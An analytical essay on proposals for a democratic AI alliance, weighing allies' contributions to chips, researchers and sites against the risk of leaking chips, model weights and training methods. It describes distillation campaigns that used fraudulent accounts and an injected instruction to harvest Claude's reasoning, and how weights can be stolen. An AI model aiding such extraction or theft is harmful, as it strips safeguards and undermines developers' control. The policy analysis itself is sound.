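# Coalition size and the risk of leaks in proposals for a democratic AI alliance

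## What a coalition gains from members and what can leak through them

In a democratic AI alliance, democracies would pool chips, researchers and access to frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given time) to stay ahead of authoritarian rivals, above all China. So far, such alliances are mostly proposals. Some describe a club that shares chips and access, while others describe a single AI system that several states build together. Where the United States takes part, it is the lead state, the member that holds most of the technology.

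The lead state has to decide on each candidate in turn. Suppose the United States already shares AI technology with Britain and is considering Japan. Japan has good researchers, firms that make chip-making equipment, and a government whose agreement would lend weight to common rules. But a hostile intelligence service might reach American secrets through Japan's ministries, laboratories, contractors or computer networks. A leak occurs whenever restricted technology reaches someone not meant to have it, whether through theft, betrayal or carelessness. Whether admitting Japan is worth the added risk depends on what Japan would contribute and exactly what the United States would share.

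### What allies bring

Most allies have little computing power of their own. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* data collection puts the American share of all AI computing power acquired since 2022 at 72% and the Chinese share at about 10%, including chips that China makes itself. All other countries share the remaining 18%. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) compared the blocs in October 2025, measuring computing power in units equal to one Nvidia H100 chip. It gave the United States 1,079,000 units, China 231,000, and the other six G7 members a combined 79,000, about 7% of the American figure. These counts must miss a great deal of hardware, since Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a world total of 17.1 million units, so the proportions are more useful than the totals.

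Allied governments plan to build large computing sites. Abecassis and colleagues counted on five European "Gigafactories", publicly supported sites with more than 100,000 AI chips each, by 2027. That now looks optimistic. In June 2026, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy reported in *The Compute Coalition* that nobody had begun construction on any of them, more than a year after the European Commission announced the programme. They estimate that all of Europe's publicly reported major AI data centres together have less computing power than a single Amazon site in Indiana that serves the AI company Anthropic.

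A data centre's location is also a poor guide to who uses it, because customers can rent computing power from another continent, as *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Some of the chips in allied countries are therefore already run by American companies, so admitting the host government would not add them to the coalition's stock.

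In the chip supply chain, however, a few allies are close to irreplaceable. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. According to Stanford HAI, TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost every leading AI chip. It also does the advanced packaging that joins processor and memory into one unit, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* tracks separately because the supply of chips depends on it. The chips use specialised high-bandwidth memory, and two of its three main makers, SK Hynix and Samsung, are South Korean. Japanese firms such as Tokyo Electron supply machines that coat and etch the silicon.

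These states contribute partly by refusing to sell certain goods to China. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the main Chinese designer of AI chips, to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. American export controls alone could not keep Huawei's output that low if Dutch, Japanese and South Korean suppliers sold China what American companies could not.

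However, companies do not automatically comply when their government joins a coalition. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, distinguish the positions that a country's firms hold in the AI supply chain from the activity on its soil. Companies headquartered in Switzerland hold nine positions, while Swiss territory hosts one. Companies headquartered in Vietnam hold one, while Vietnamese territory hosts four. They argue that neither kind of link is enough to establish that the government has control. A lead state considering a candidate would want to know whether the candidate's government has the legal power to stop an export, and whether it would use that power.

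Abecassis and colleagues report that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers either come from a country other than the United States and China or now work in one. The figure includes people who left home long ago, so it measures the pool that other states might recruit from, not the staff they already have. It supports a project outside the United States better than an American-led one, which may already have many of these people.

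Allies' electricity and sites are of mixed value to a coalition. Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model of a 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries and found that speed of construction mattered more than any other factor. A year's delay would cost an American facility about $543 million over its life, while doubling the electricity price would cost $441 million. New American data centres typically wait one to three years for a grid connection, though the wait in Northern Virginia can reach seven. Many allies are slower, with waits of up to ten years in the Netherlands, up to seven in Germany, five to seven in Britain and more than five in the region around Tokyo. Canada and Finland do better, and in the model both would overtake the United States if American projects slipped by a year. Phillips-Robins and colleagues call their conclusions tentative because much of the relevant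 data is proprietary, but it seems safe to say that an ally's land and power help only where a company can get connected sooner than at home.

Legitimacy is the hardest contribution to measure. If several democracies agree to rules on testing or military use, other states have more reason to accept them than if the United States had written them alone. Admitting more states may also prevent rival projects. Abecassis and colleagues argue that a state without frontier AI must either depend on foreign systems, whose owners can cut it off, or use less AI and fall behind, so such states should build a frontier model together. The figures on computing power cast doubt on whether they could afford to. But if they succeeded, a second group of laboratories would hold secrets much like the American ones, and the United States would have no say in how they were protected.

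### Chips and hosted access

A coalition can share chips, hosted access, model weights and algorithmic secrets, listed here in order of increasing exposure. Exposure means how much a recipient could lose or give away, and how little the lead state could do about it afterwards.

Chips come first because a finished AI chip gives its holder computing power but not the knowledge to train a frontier model, and copying it would take a factory that China does not have. Chips leak through diversion, when a buyer in a permitted country orders them and ships them on. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares Chinese and Malaysian customs records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The mismatch is indirect evidence, since two customs services can classify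 the same goods differently, but the gap is large.

Epoch AI estimates that smuggling by all routes through 2025 brought China between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents. The middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the computing power in China. The range is wide because of the evidence available, which consists partly of cases of diversion and partly of signs of resale inside China, such as sale contracts, interviews and photographs of the chips. Some chips probably appear in both kinds of evidence.

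The United States cannot recover a smuggled chip, but it can stop the next shipment to the same buyer. The loss is also limited because the chip can do only a fixed amount of work each day and becomes outdated as newer chips appear.

Hosted access means using a model over a network while the provider keeps the weights. It is the easiest form of sharing to withdraw, since the provider can close an account at once. Allies dislike it for the same reason. Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that a military relying on a foreign provider might have its access throttled in a crisis.

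The provider cannot withdraw the answers it has already given. In distillation, a developer trains one model on another model's answers, without needing its weights. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A competitor can do it too, if it can ask enough questions. Anthropic does not sell access to its Claude models in China. Even so, its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges to three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, which used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Commercial resellers ran many of these accounts in large networks and replaced each one that Anthropic banned.

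That was in February. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes the largest campaign the company has measured to operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba. The campaign involved over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026, about 1.6 million a day. The operators added a fixed instruction to each request that made Claude write out its reasoning before its answer. They turned the resulting text into training examples for Alibaba's Qwen models. When Anthropic banned a first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic soon moved to a second pool.

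These findings come from a company with a commercial interest in the matter, but American agencies broadly agree with them. The joint advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, September 2026) accuses six Chinese companies, including Alibaba, of distillation campaigns and calls for allied nations to share information about them. Its details deserve some caution, because it lists GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, among the models that DeepSeek had distilled by mid-2025.

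This bears only partly on allies, because the distillers posed as ordinary customers of products on public sale and did not need help from any allied government. They did use allied territory as cover, with most of the 5,380 accounts in one network that Moonshot used appearing to be in Singapore and Japan. Anthropic had seen no distillation attempts against its Mythos models, which it does not offer to the general public. That fits the idea that hosted access for a short list of vetted users is much safer than general sale, though an absence of detected attempts is weak evidence. Vetted users also make fewer requests, so distillation would have less traffic to hide in.

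A distilled model picks up much of the original's reasoning ability but loses its safeguards against misuse. Because its maker still needs chips to train it, smuggled chips make answers stolen from the original more useful, so the two kinds of leak can compound.

### Weights and algorithmic secrets

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without its maker and remove its safeguards. The files may run to terabytes, but AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) observes that copying them is trivial for someone with unrestricted access. The lead state cannot then cut off access by closing an account, and it may never learn that a copy exists.

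An ally can come to hold a model's weights without being given them. If an American company runs its model in a data centre in Finland, a copy of the weights is in Finland. So when a coalition gains sites and electricity from an ally, it often takes on this level of exposure too, even if the agreement between the governments mentions only hosted access.

The security of a model's weights depends on the attack surface, which is all the people, sites, suppliers and networks through which someone can reach them. RAND, an American research organisation, has proposed five levels of protection for AI models. The lowest is meant to stop amateurs, and the highest a state intelligence service with a thousand or more staff. Such a service might break into networks, recruit employees, tamper with hardware before delivery and read a facility's electromagnetic emissions, all in one operation lasting years.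 Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's study, told AI Frontiers that there is not yet a reliable way to connect a model to the internet and be sure that an attacker cannot extract the weights.

People are the hardest part of the attack surface to secure. Governments vet people before clearing them to see classified material, which makes betrayal less likely, but an insider can still misuse legitimate access. After the contractor Edward Snowden took classified files from the National Security Agency in 2013, the agency began monitoring its staff for unusual behaviour and requiring two people to approve sensitive actions. Vetting is harder in a coalition because each government vets its own citizens, and the lead state must either accept the results or repeat the work.

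Two things limit the risk from stolen weights. First, most work in an AI laboratory does not require direct access to the full weights, according to Nevo, so the strictest rules could apply to small groups. Second, models become outdated quickly, so a thief gains roughly the difference in capability between the stolen model and the best one available without stealing. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that freely downloadable models lag closed ones by three months to more than six, depending on the comparison. During that time, a thief might still use the model to do great harm, for instance in cyberattacks.

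Algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods for training better models, lack both limits. A laboratory cannot confine them to a guarded computer, because the researchers who improve a model have to know them and can carry them in their heads. The same method helps with the next model as well as the present one. It can also substitute for hardware, so it is especially valuable to a rival short of chips. Abecassis and colleagues cite DeepSeek as a company that came near the frontier cheaply through better design, but NSA, CISA and FBI reply that its published training cost of $5.6 million leaves out the data it took by distillation.

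A government can prosecute a researcher who passes on a method, or forbid one to work for a rival, but nobody can make the recipient unlearn it. The leak may also go unnoticed, because nothing goes missing. This is a problem for any coalition that wants allied researchers to do more than routine work, since they can contribute to a frontier model only if they see how its makers train it. Vetting them all may not be feasible. By one count that AI Frontiers cites, nearly half of top-tier AI researchers took their first degree in China, and a standard American background check can take months or years.

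## Proposals for a club of democracies that shares chips and access

Proposals for a democratic AI alliance tend to have two levels of membership. A few states in an inner ring share the secrets, while more states in an outer ring share the benefits, such as medicines developed with AI's help or hosted access to models. In theory, the lead state can then admit a hundred countries to the outer ring without giving any of them access to the model weights. Whether this works in practice depends on who joins each ring and what they receive, and the best-known proposals differ considerably on both.

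### A close alliance, with benefits for the rest

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, set out an early version of this proposal in *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He predicts that the US government will take charge of frontier AI by 2027 or 2028. The leading laboratories would merge more or less voluntarily, and a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site to try to build superintelligence, meaning AI systems much smarter than humans. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of only months in superintelligence could decide a war.

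Aschenbrenner wants a tight alliance of democracies to develop superintelligence. His model is the Quebec Agreement, the secret wartime pact in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their work on atomic weapons. He would include Britain because Google DeepMind is there, Japan and South Korea for their part in the chip supply chain, and NATO or other core allies for their industry. So a country qualifies mainly by what it can contribute, though he also hopes partners would act as a check on how anyone used superintelligence.

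This alliance might not be very tight. The leaders of two countries signed the Quebec Agreement, whereas an alliance of all NATO members, Japan and South Korea would include 34 countries. Aschenbrenner does not say what information each member could access. He treats South Korea and DeepMind as parts of one united effort, but South Korea could supply memory chips without learning any algorithmic secrets, while DeepMind's researchers would need to know them.

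Everyone else would get an offer modelled on Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 programme, which helped countries use nuclear technology peacefully if they gave up military uses. Aschenbrenner proposes sharing the peaceful benefits of superintelligence with a broad group of countries, including non-democracies, and promising not to use it offensively against them. In return, they would give up any superintelligence projects of their own, make safety commitments about the AI they deploy, and accept limits on uses with military potential. He wants the United States to stop Russia, North Korea, Iran and terrorist groups from using superintelligence to develop weapons, by force if necessary. He also expects developers to release models a couple of years behind the frontier for anyone to download, so outsiders could use those without accepting any deal.

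One of Aschenbrenner's main reasons for wanting a government project is that he believes private laboratories cannot stop China from stealing their weights and methods. His remedies are extreme vetting, constant monitoring, work in rooms built for classified material and limits on researchers' freedom to leave. He would also put the largest computing clusters in the United States, which would leave fewer foreign sites with a copy of the weights. But he is writing about American laboratories, and he does not discuss whether allied governments would put their own researchers under the same regime, or what the United States would do if one of them refused.

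Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, checked Aschenbrenner's forecasts against events up to 21 May 2026 and found that most of the technical ones had come true or were on course, but most of the political ones had not. The laboratories had not merged, no coordinated coalition of democracies had formed, and American export controls had loosened. Some of the deadlines run to 2027 or later, so it is too early to call these political forecasts wrong.

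### A small circle for dangerous work

Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024), in *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, propose a coalition with a narrower purpose. Their co-authors are Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Jason Matheny of RAND. They take no position on how soon AI might surpass humans. They want allies to find out together what hostile governments and terrorists could do with the most advanced models, and to prepare countermeasures. This would include training models to be capable of terrible harm, much as vaccine researchers have to handle dangerous pathogens.

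The inner circle would begin with the United States and Britain, whose AI safety institutes had already signed an agreement and begun testing unreleased models together. Further members would have to be "ready, willing, and able". The authors warn against automatically extending the circle to the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. That alliance grew out of intercepting enemy signals in the Second World War, and they want governments to decide the scope of an AI coalition on its own merits. They name no other candidates, but say approaching more allies might be one of the hardest decisions of 2025.

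Of the proposals for a club, the one by Zelikow and colleagues comes closest to requiring members to be able to keep secrets. They think the evaluation work will probably need the highest of RAND's five security levels, which companies are unlikely to reach without government help. They add that only a few governments may be able to protect the data centres and networks involved. However, they do not estimate how the risk of leaks changes when a third or fourth country joins.

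They also see a drawback to too much secrecy. In their view, American arms export rules are bound to obstruct international work. The best researchers come from many countries, and enough of them have to believe that the project makes many countries safer, not just one. A coalition that excluded foreigners might leak less, but it could lose people it needs.

The authors sketch a group around the small circle for the states that dominate the supply of AI hardware outside China: the United States, Japan, Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Israel. In one version, the leading AI producers would share the benefits of safe AI systems with states that accepted safeguards on their own AI, and might enforce the bargain through export controls. The authors consider this worth exploring but do not endorse it. They would also welcome China into a broader suppliers' group if it set up an AI safety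 institute. They point out that allies who cooperate on nuclear weapons also sit in the wider Nuclear Suppliers Group. A group that shares rules and not technology can admit even a rival without exposing much.

Beyond the suppliers, many more countries could take part in safety meetings and scientific reports, as China and about thirty others were already doing. So Zelikow and colleagues would exclude outsiders from the most sensitive work but have no general plan to deny them chips.

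### A coalition that keeps growing

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed an "entente" of democracies that would secure its supply chain, scale up AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chip-making equipment. The entente would use military superiority as leverage, while offering a share of AI's benefits to more and more countries in exchange for supporting its strategy to promote democracy. Eventually, even its worst adversaries would be better off giving up the competition and accepting the same offer. Like Aschenbrenner, Amodei compared this to Atoms for Peace.

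In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, he proposes letting many of these recipients become members. The coalition would start with ideologically aligned democracies, then admit less aligned countries willing to meet its standards, and ideally grow to include the whole world. The standards are mostly about conduct. Members would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards for civil liberties, and they would coordinate their rules on testing dangerous models. Each would keep full authority over its own affairs.

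Members would "freely share" chips and chip-making equipment with each other and work together to deny both to adversaries. They would also harmonise the approval of new medicines, coordinate economic policy if AI destroyed jobs, and defend each other with AI-powered drones, cyberdefences and shared intelligence. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) supports such broad cooperation, arguing that no democracy, not even the United States, can build the world's AI infrastructure alone.

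Amodei's list for mutual defence includes classified computing power and AI-driven research, though he does not propose giving members the weights of frontier models or the methods for training them. If several allies ran frontier models on their own classified machines, each would have a copy of the weights to protect.

He discusses the theft of weights only as a problem for companies, which he says should meet strong security standards, stage attacks on their own systems and work with the government against major threats. He does not mention theft through a member state or ask whether a candidate for membership can vet its staff, guard a data centre or police re-exports. The omission matters most for chips, which smugglers already seem to get into China through Malaysia. If chips moved freely inside a coalition that hoped to include the whole world, smugglers could evade its embargo through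 the member with the weakest customs controls. The coalition could keep checks on trade between members, but then it would not be sharing chips freely.

Amodei comes closer to the problem in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay he wrote between the other two, where he warns that a less democratic government could seize a large data centre on its territory and use the AI inside for its own ends. He considers this a smaller danger than China's AI industry. He also sees some advantage in building abroad if companies from democracies control the sites, but advises caution about very large data centres in countries with weak legal safeguards. Some of those countries might be among the less aligned states he would later invite to join.

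Anthropic has a stricter rule for its own customers. Chhabra (2025) testified for the company before the US Senate that since September 2025 it has refused access to any firm, wherever it is based, whose majority owners are headquartered in a restricted region such as China. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore, for example, cannot sign up openly. The rule does little against distillers who lie about who they are, but a coalition could use a similar rule to screen companies as well as countries.

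Amodei also has a commercial interest, since Anthropic sells access to frontier models and a chip embargo holds back its Chinese competitors. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* notes that Anthropic had filed a draft for a stock market listing earlier the same month.

### The lunch at Évian

About a week after the essay came out, Amodei was among about a dozen technology executives who had a closed lunch with President Trump and the other G7 leaders. The lunch took place on 17 June 2026, the last day of the G7 summit in Évian-les-Bains, France. The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* reports, citing CNBC's anonymous sources, that Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a US-led coalition to shape international rules and standards. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly agreed that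 the United States could lead one.

Amodei suggested that the countries cooperate on structured access to frontier models (roughly, hosted access on agreed conditions) and on trade in chips and components that excludes China. He also wanted them to work together on cyber operations, intelligence and preventing bioterrorism. Most of these kinds of sharing are less exposed to leaks.

Axios' *New global order* (2026) confirmed some of the executives' remarks. Amodei urged the leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter", and Hassabis asked for a US-led standards body that would work closely with other democracies. Such a body would not need to share chips or models, so the two men may agree less than their joint call suggests.

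Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed an international forum instead. It would set globally accepted testing standards, provide impartial expert analysis of AI systems' capabilities and dangers, and give nations a place to cooperate. As reported, the proposal has no membership test and no chips to hand out or withhold. That makes it a poor way to stay ahead of China, but it could include many countries without sharing secrets with any of them. It is unclear whether China would have a seat. A standard can hardly be globally accepted without China, yet according to Axios, Altman joined Amodei and Hassabis in urging Western powers to keep democracies dominant in AI. Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026) reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said after the lunch that governments and companies had discussed creating such a forum.

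Nobody made a binding commitment. The other leaders also had a new reason to be wary of relying on American models. Five days earlier, the US government had imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, and the company had switched them off worldwide.

### The danger of a race

Max Tegmark, who leads an AI safety research group at MIT, thinks that a coalition like Amodei's would be dangerous even if it never leaked anything. In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), he objects above all to the plan to scale up quickly. He expects that if the West races to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can perform essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as a human), China will almost certainly race too, and both will cut corners on safety. Tegmark calls this a "suicide race" because he thinks that someone will build such a system before anyone knows how to control it, so the winner would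 be no better off than the loser, unlike in an ordinary arms race.

He proposes that each country set binding safety standards for AI out of self-interest, as countries already do for medicines and aircraft. Companies could sell AI tools that people can control, but could not deploy general intelligence until they had shown quantitatively that it was safe. He compares this to jet engines, whose makers must quantify the failure rate, now below 0.0001% per hour. Once the United States and China each had such standards, they would have reason to harmonise them and press everyone else to follow.

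In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argues that authoritarian states would keep going if democracies stopped developing AI, and that nobody can enforce an agreement. He proposes denying those states chips, which he thinks could slow them by a few years, and having democracies use that time to build AI more carefully. In a pair of scenarios for 2028, Anthropic argues that the United States is most likely to engage China successfully on safety if it defends its lead in computing power.

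The disagreement is partly about which disaster is more likely. One reader replied to Tegmark that someone who fears permanent authoritarian rule more than a loss of control will find the entente much more attractive. It is also about whether a coalition would use its lead for safety. Amodei has moved somewhat towards Tegmark on this, since his 2026 essay calls for mandatory testing of the most powerful models and a government power to block dangerous ones. But testing takes time, so a coalition can do it without falling behind only while it has a lead.

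A leak would shorten that lead. Aschenbrenner argues that once China has stolen the weights from American laboratories, American precautions are not enough, because everyone also depends on China's precautions. A theft through an ally would have the same effect. Chip controls would limit the damage, since a thief still needs hardware to run a stolen model at scale. But Amodei's reply to Tegmark seems to mean that the coalition must keep secrets well, and he has not explained how it would do that as it grows.

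### Who writes the rules

In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, published four days before the lunch at Évian, Ryan (2026) welcomes Amodei's call for binding tests but doubts that a closed club can make them work internationally. An engineered disease or an AI system out of control would harm members and non-members alike. To verify that nobody is creating such dangers, inspectors need access to the places where they arise, including countries the club does not trust. Ryan also argues that rules are legitimate only if the states expected to follow them helped shape them. He objects that Amodei's essay mentions developing countries only once, as recipients of benefits, although many are badly exposed to biological and cyber attacks.

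He would start a United Nations process on verification and give the most exposed states a central role in setting standards. A body broader than any one coalition would have the authority to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. His precedents are the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which included rivals as well as friends.

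The record of universal agreements is mixed at best. Zelikow and colleagues call the precedents for biological and chemical weapons discouraging, and recall that the United States and the Soviet Union took eighteen years to reach their first nuclear arms control agreement. Ryan concedes that negotiators spent a decade on inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention before the United States rejected the draft in 2001. He concludes that governments should start early on AI. That advice is sensible, but it offers little to a government that expects decisive AI systems within a year or two.

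A certifying body would also create a new way for secrets to leak. Evaluators can learn a lot about a model through hosted access. But Zelikow and colleagues expect them to explore what an enemy could train a model to do, which may require much deeper access, perhaps to the weights. The lead state would trust fewer governments to run more thorough tests.

The outer ring that Aschenbrenner describes would include many countries while keeping them away from the secrets, but it would probably not satisfy Ryan. The outer states would receive benefits and a promise of restraint, and would give up their own projects in return. Many might accept, which would be valuable if it prevented rival laboratories, but their support might last only as long as the benefits did. The inner ring most needs restraint from states that could build a good model or get one elsewhere, and those states are the best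 able to refuse. Zelikow and colleagues already thought in 2024 that the best freely downloadable model might be Chinese.

Atoms for Peace is a popular precedent for an outer ring of states that only receives benefits, but it fits that design imperfectly. Many countries without nuclear weapons belong to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which grew out of Atoms for Peace, and they vote on its policies. An AI coalition could similarly let outer states vote on how developers test models, which uses to forbid and how to distribute the benefits, without giving them any weights or training methods. Governments would publish most rules of this kind anyway, so giving more states a vote on them should add very little to the risk of leaks.

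A vote would not let outer states check what the inner ring does in secret. If the inner ring promised not to use superintelligence against them, they would largely have to take its word. Amodei's approach has an advantage because a country that meets the standards can become a full member and see more of what the coalition does. But he does not say whether late entrants would see as much as founders. Giving them equal access would bring the coalition legitimacy by exposing its secrets to more and more states, while giving them less would put them in an outer ring.

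## Proposals for an AI system built jointly by several states

A club of democracies can give an ally chips and hosted access without revealing how to train a frontier model, but states that build a model together have to share that knowledge. If Germany contributes engineers, they have to read the training code and learn which experiments failed. If it contributes a data centre, the weights are in that building while the model trains there. If its government votes on whether to release the model, its officials need to know what the model can do. Joint building therefore spreads weights and algorithmic secrets to every country that does a substantial share of the work, and a lead state can almost never take them back.

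A change in training methods could spread the model's weights to more countries. Developers used to need enormous numbers of chips in one place, which ruled out most European sites. In *Pooling Europe's compute*, Andersson Lipcsey and Negele (2026) argue for distributed training, in which data centres in different countries work on the same model. In one common version, each site trains its own copy for a while, then the sites average their copies and continue training from the result. A coalition could use this to combine data centres that are each too small to train the model alone, but if it trained in five countries this way, all five would hold a full copy of the weights. Distributed training may not be practical yet. In *Access is Not Safety*, Wan, Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey (2026) concede that nobody has demonstrated the newest techniques at the scale of the largest frontier models.

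### An Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill, is the most detailed plan for a project that includes the United States. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI. MacAskill proposes that a coalition of mostly democratic governments oversee the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. He is only tentatively in favour and expects many of his details to be wrong. His model is Intelsat, the organisation through which the United States and its allies set up a global satellite communications system in the 1960s.

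Forethought's proposed project would have nine founders. Five are the Five Eyes countries, which already have arrangements for sharing sensitive information. The other four are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which supply essential parts of the chip industry. Taiwan makes almost all the leading AI chips but would not be a founder, because Forethought wants to improve the chances that China will join. Other governments and large companies could buy shares and become members if they accepted the rules.

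The United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other eight founders 15% between them. All countries in good standing, members or not, would divide 10%, and later members and companies could buy the remaining 23%. Votes would be proportional to shares, except that companies would get none, so the United States could settle most questions alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. Until the 23% is sold, the United States would own 52 of the 77 percentage points allotted, which is just over two-thirds of the votes if unsold shares do not count. In that case, only the need for other founders' agreement would stop it from making major decisions alone, and the draft treaty attached to the plan omits that requirement.

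One of the major decisions is whether to exclude an applicant that is willing to invest and follow the rules. If the founders' agreement is required, the United States could not keep out a country it distrusted without persuading five other founders. Security rules are not on the list of major decisions, however, so the United States could presumably write those alone. It might have to admit a country it thought likely to leak secrets, but it could limit what that country saw. Members would also gain the right to buy frontier chips, so China, if it accepted the invitation, could legally buy the chips that Amodei's coalition is meant to deny it.

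Forethought wants the project to have a monopoly on AGI, at least for a short time. Members would not train any model using more than 10^27 computing operations unless the project approved and inspectors checked that the model could not do much to automate AI research. The project would hire one or more existing companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. It would have no close competitor, so it could pause for a few months at a dangerous point. Forethought also thinks a monopoly would make it easier to secure the model weights.

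Half the project's computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of every founding state would have access to switches that could shut the data centres down, and each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights. These measures are mainly meant to stop the United States from seizing the project once it had built AGI. The shutdown switches might even create a weakness, since a hostile intelligence service that could not steal the model might shut it down through the least careful of the nine governments.

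Countries outside the project would also receive benefits. Forethought states that one purpose of these is to discourage them from stealing the model weights. A country in good standing would get cheap, restricted hosted access to the AI system, a share of the profits, the right to trade in AI products, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. It would lose all of these if it trained a frontier model without permission or launched cyberattacks on members.

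Offering benefits to countries in good standing could deter a government from stealing the model's weights if it expected to be caught. But a state that stole them undetected would keep both the model and the benefits. Even if the theft were detected, revoking a country's good standing is a major decision, and members that traded heavily with the culprit might block it. The offer is probably more effective against open competition than against theft, because a large training run is much harder to hide.

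The plan acknowledges in one line that a project with more actors could be harder to secure than an American one, but it doesn't estimate how much harder. The draft treaty defines a secure model as one that even a state's cyberattack could not steal, and nobody knows how to guarantee that for a model connected to the internet. Forethought offers one reason an international project might be better protected. Leading American researchers might be reluctant to work for their own government, especially under an unpopular president, and more willing to put up with burdensome security for a project with more widely shared control. That is plausible, but it rests on a guess about what researchers would accept.

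### What the real Intelsat shared

The United States could have built the Intelsat satellite system alone. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), it chose to work with allies largely because it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, and a system imposed by one country would have spoiled that. The United States started with 60.1% of the votes in 1964, and the rules kept its share above half no matter how many countries joined. Fourteen kinds of important decision also needed allied votes worth 12.5% of the total. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously. Intelsat had covered the globe by 1969.

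A lead state can share some control and still get what it wants quickly, as happened with Intelsat. Intelsat is a much less helpful guide to secrecy, because its members had free access to all its inventions and technical data. An AGI project that copied this rule would give its algorithmic secrets to everyone who bought a share. Intelsat could be so open partly because the sensitive work happened elsewhere. Armed forces set up their own classified satellites, and American arms export rules made it hard for Intelsat to get technical information from them.

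Forethought recognises that AGI would have far more important military uses, and suggests either limiting membership to the Five Eyes or giving a few founders full access to the technology and other members less. The later plan has nine founders, four of them outside the Five Eyes. Those four are included for their power over the chip supply, which is a good reason to include them but little evidence of how well they keep secrets.

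### A partnership without the United States

The blueprint by Abecassis and colleagues, which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published in November 2025, leaves out the United States. It is meant for "bridge powers", countries with good researchers, data and some computing power but not enough to keep up at the frontier alone. They would pool all three because of the expense. Abecassis and colleagues project that by 2028 a leading training run will cost about $6.6 billion and a leading computing cluster about $20.6 billion. Members could also share the cost of cleaning data and paying experts to label it, and the partnership would have access to some national datasets that its American competitors would not.

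Some features of the design would help keep secrets, even where the authors chose them for other reasons. The partnership would have only a few core sites, fewer than it has members, because good researchers work better in large groups. Countries could take part at different levels, from founding member to research partner, and the authors say these levels should take national security risks into account. They also want to avoid computing power that outsiders own or host, because a foreign provider could steal data and algorithms, tamper with a model or cut the partnership off. The chips would still be mostly American designs, so the partnership would depend on the United States for hardware even if it owned every building.

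The blueprint has no section on security. Abecassis and colleagues do not say who would vet the staff, which members could hold the weights or what would happen to a member that lost them. They do note that leading laboratories rely on trade secrets rather than patents. Unlike a patented invention, a trade secret is worth little once a rival knows it. An agreement would have to protect the intellectual property that members already own and provide for sharing what they develop together, including industrial secrets. Such sharing would expose new methods to theft in more countries.

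They also cite a Franco-British collaboration as evidence that countries can pool computing power without pooling sensitive data. The collaboration uses federated learning, which trains a shared model while each country's data stays within its borders. This protects data such as hospital records, but the model still has to be sent between sites, so a partnership worried about theft of the weights would need a different safeguard.

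The number of countries that would take part is unclear. Wan and colleagues, one of whom helped write the blueprint, suggest starting with a small group and expanding once its institutions have matured. Sweden might contribute low-carbon electricity and researchers, while other members supply more chips. The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* proposes starting with a much larger group, made up of the states of the European Union and the European Economic Area and trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. If all of them joined, there would be 33 members. It suggests tiers of membership to protect sensitive technology as more countries join, but a project of that size would need them from the start.

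A project of this kind might have little worth stealing at first, because Europe's shortage of computing power would probably keep its models behind the frontier. But if the partnership did reach the frontier, it would become a second place from which to steal frontier methods, run by governments that had never jointly guarded anything like them. The Future Society, a policy research organisation, warns that foreign companies, or the governments that license them, may refuse to place frontier weights in Europe at all if security there falls below a certain standard.

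### One project or several

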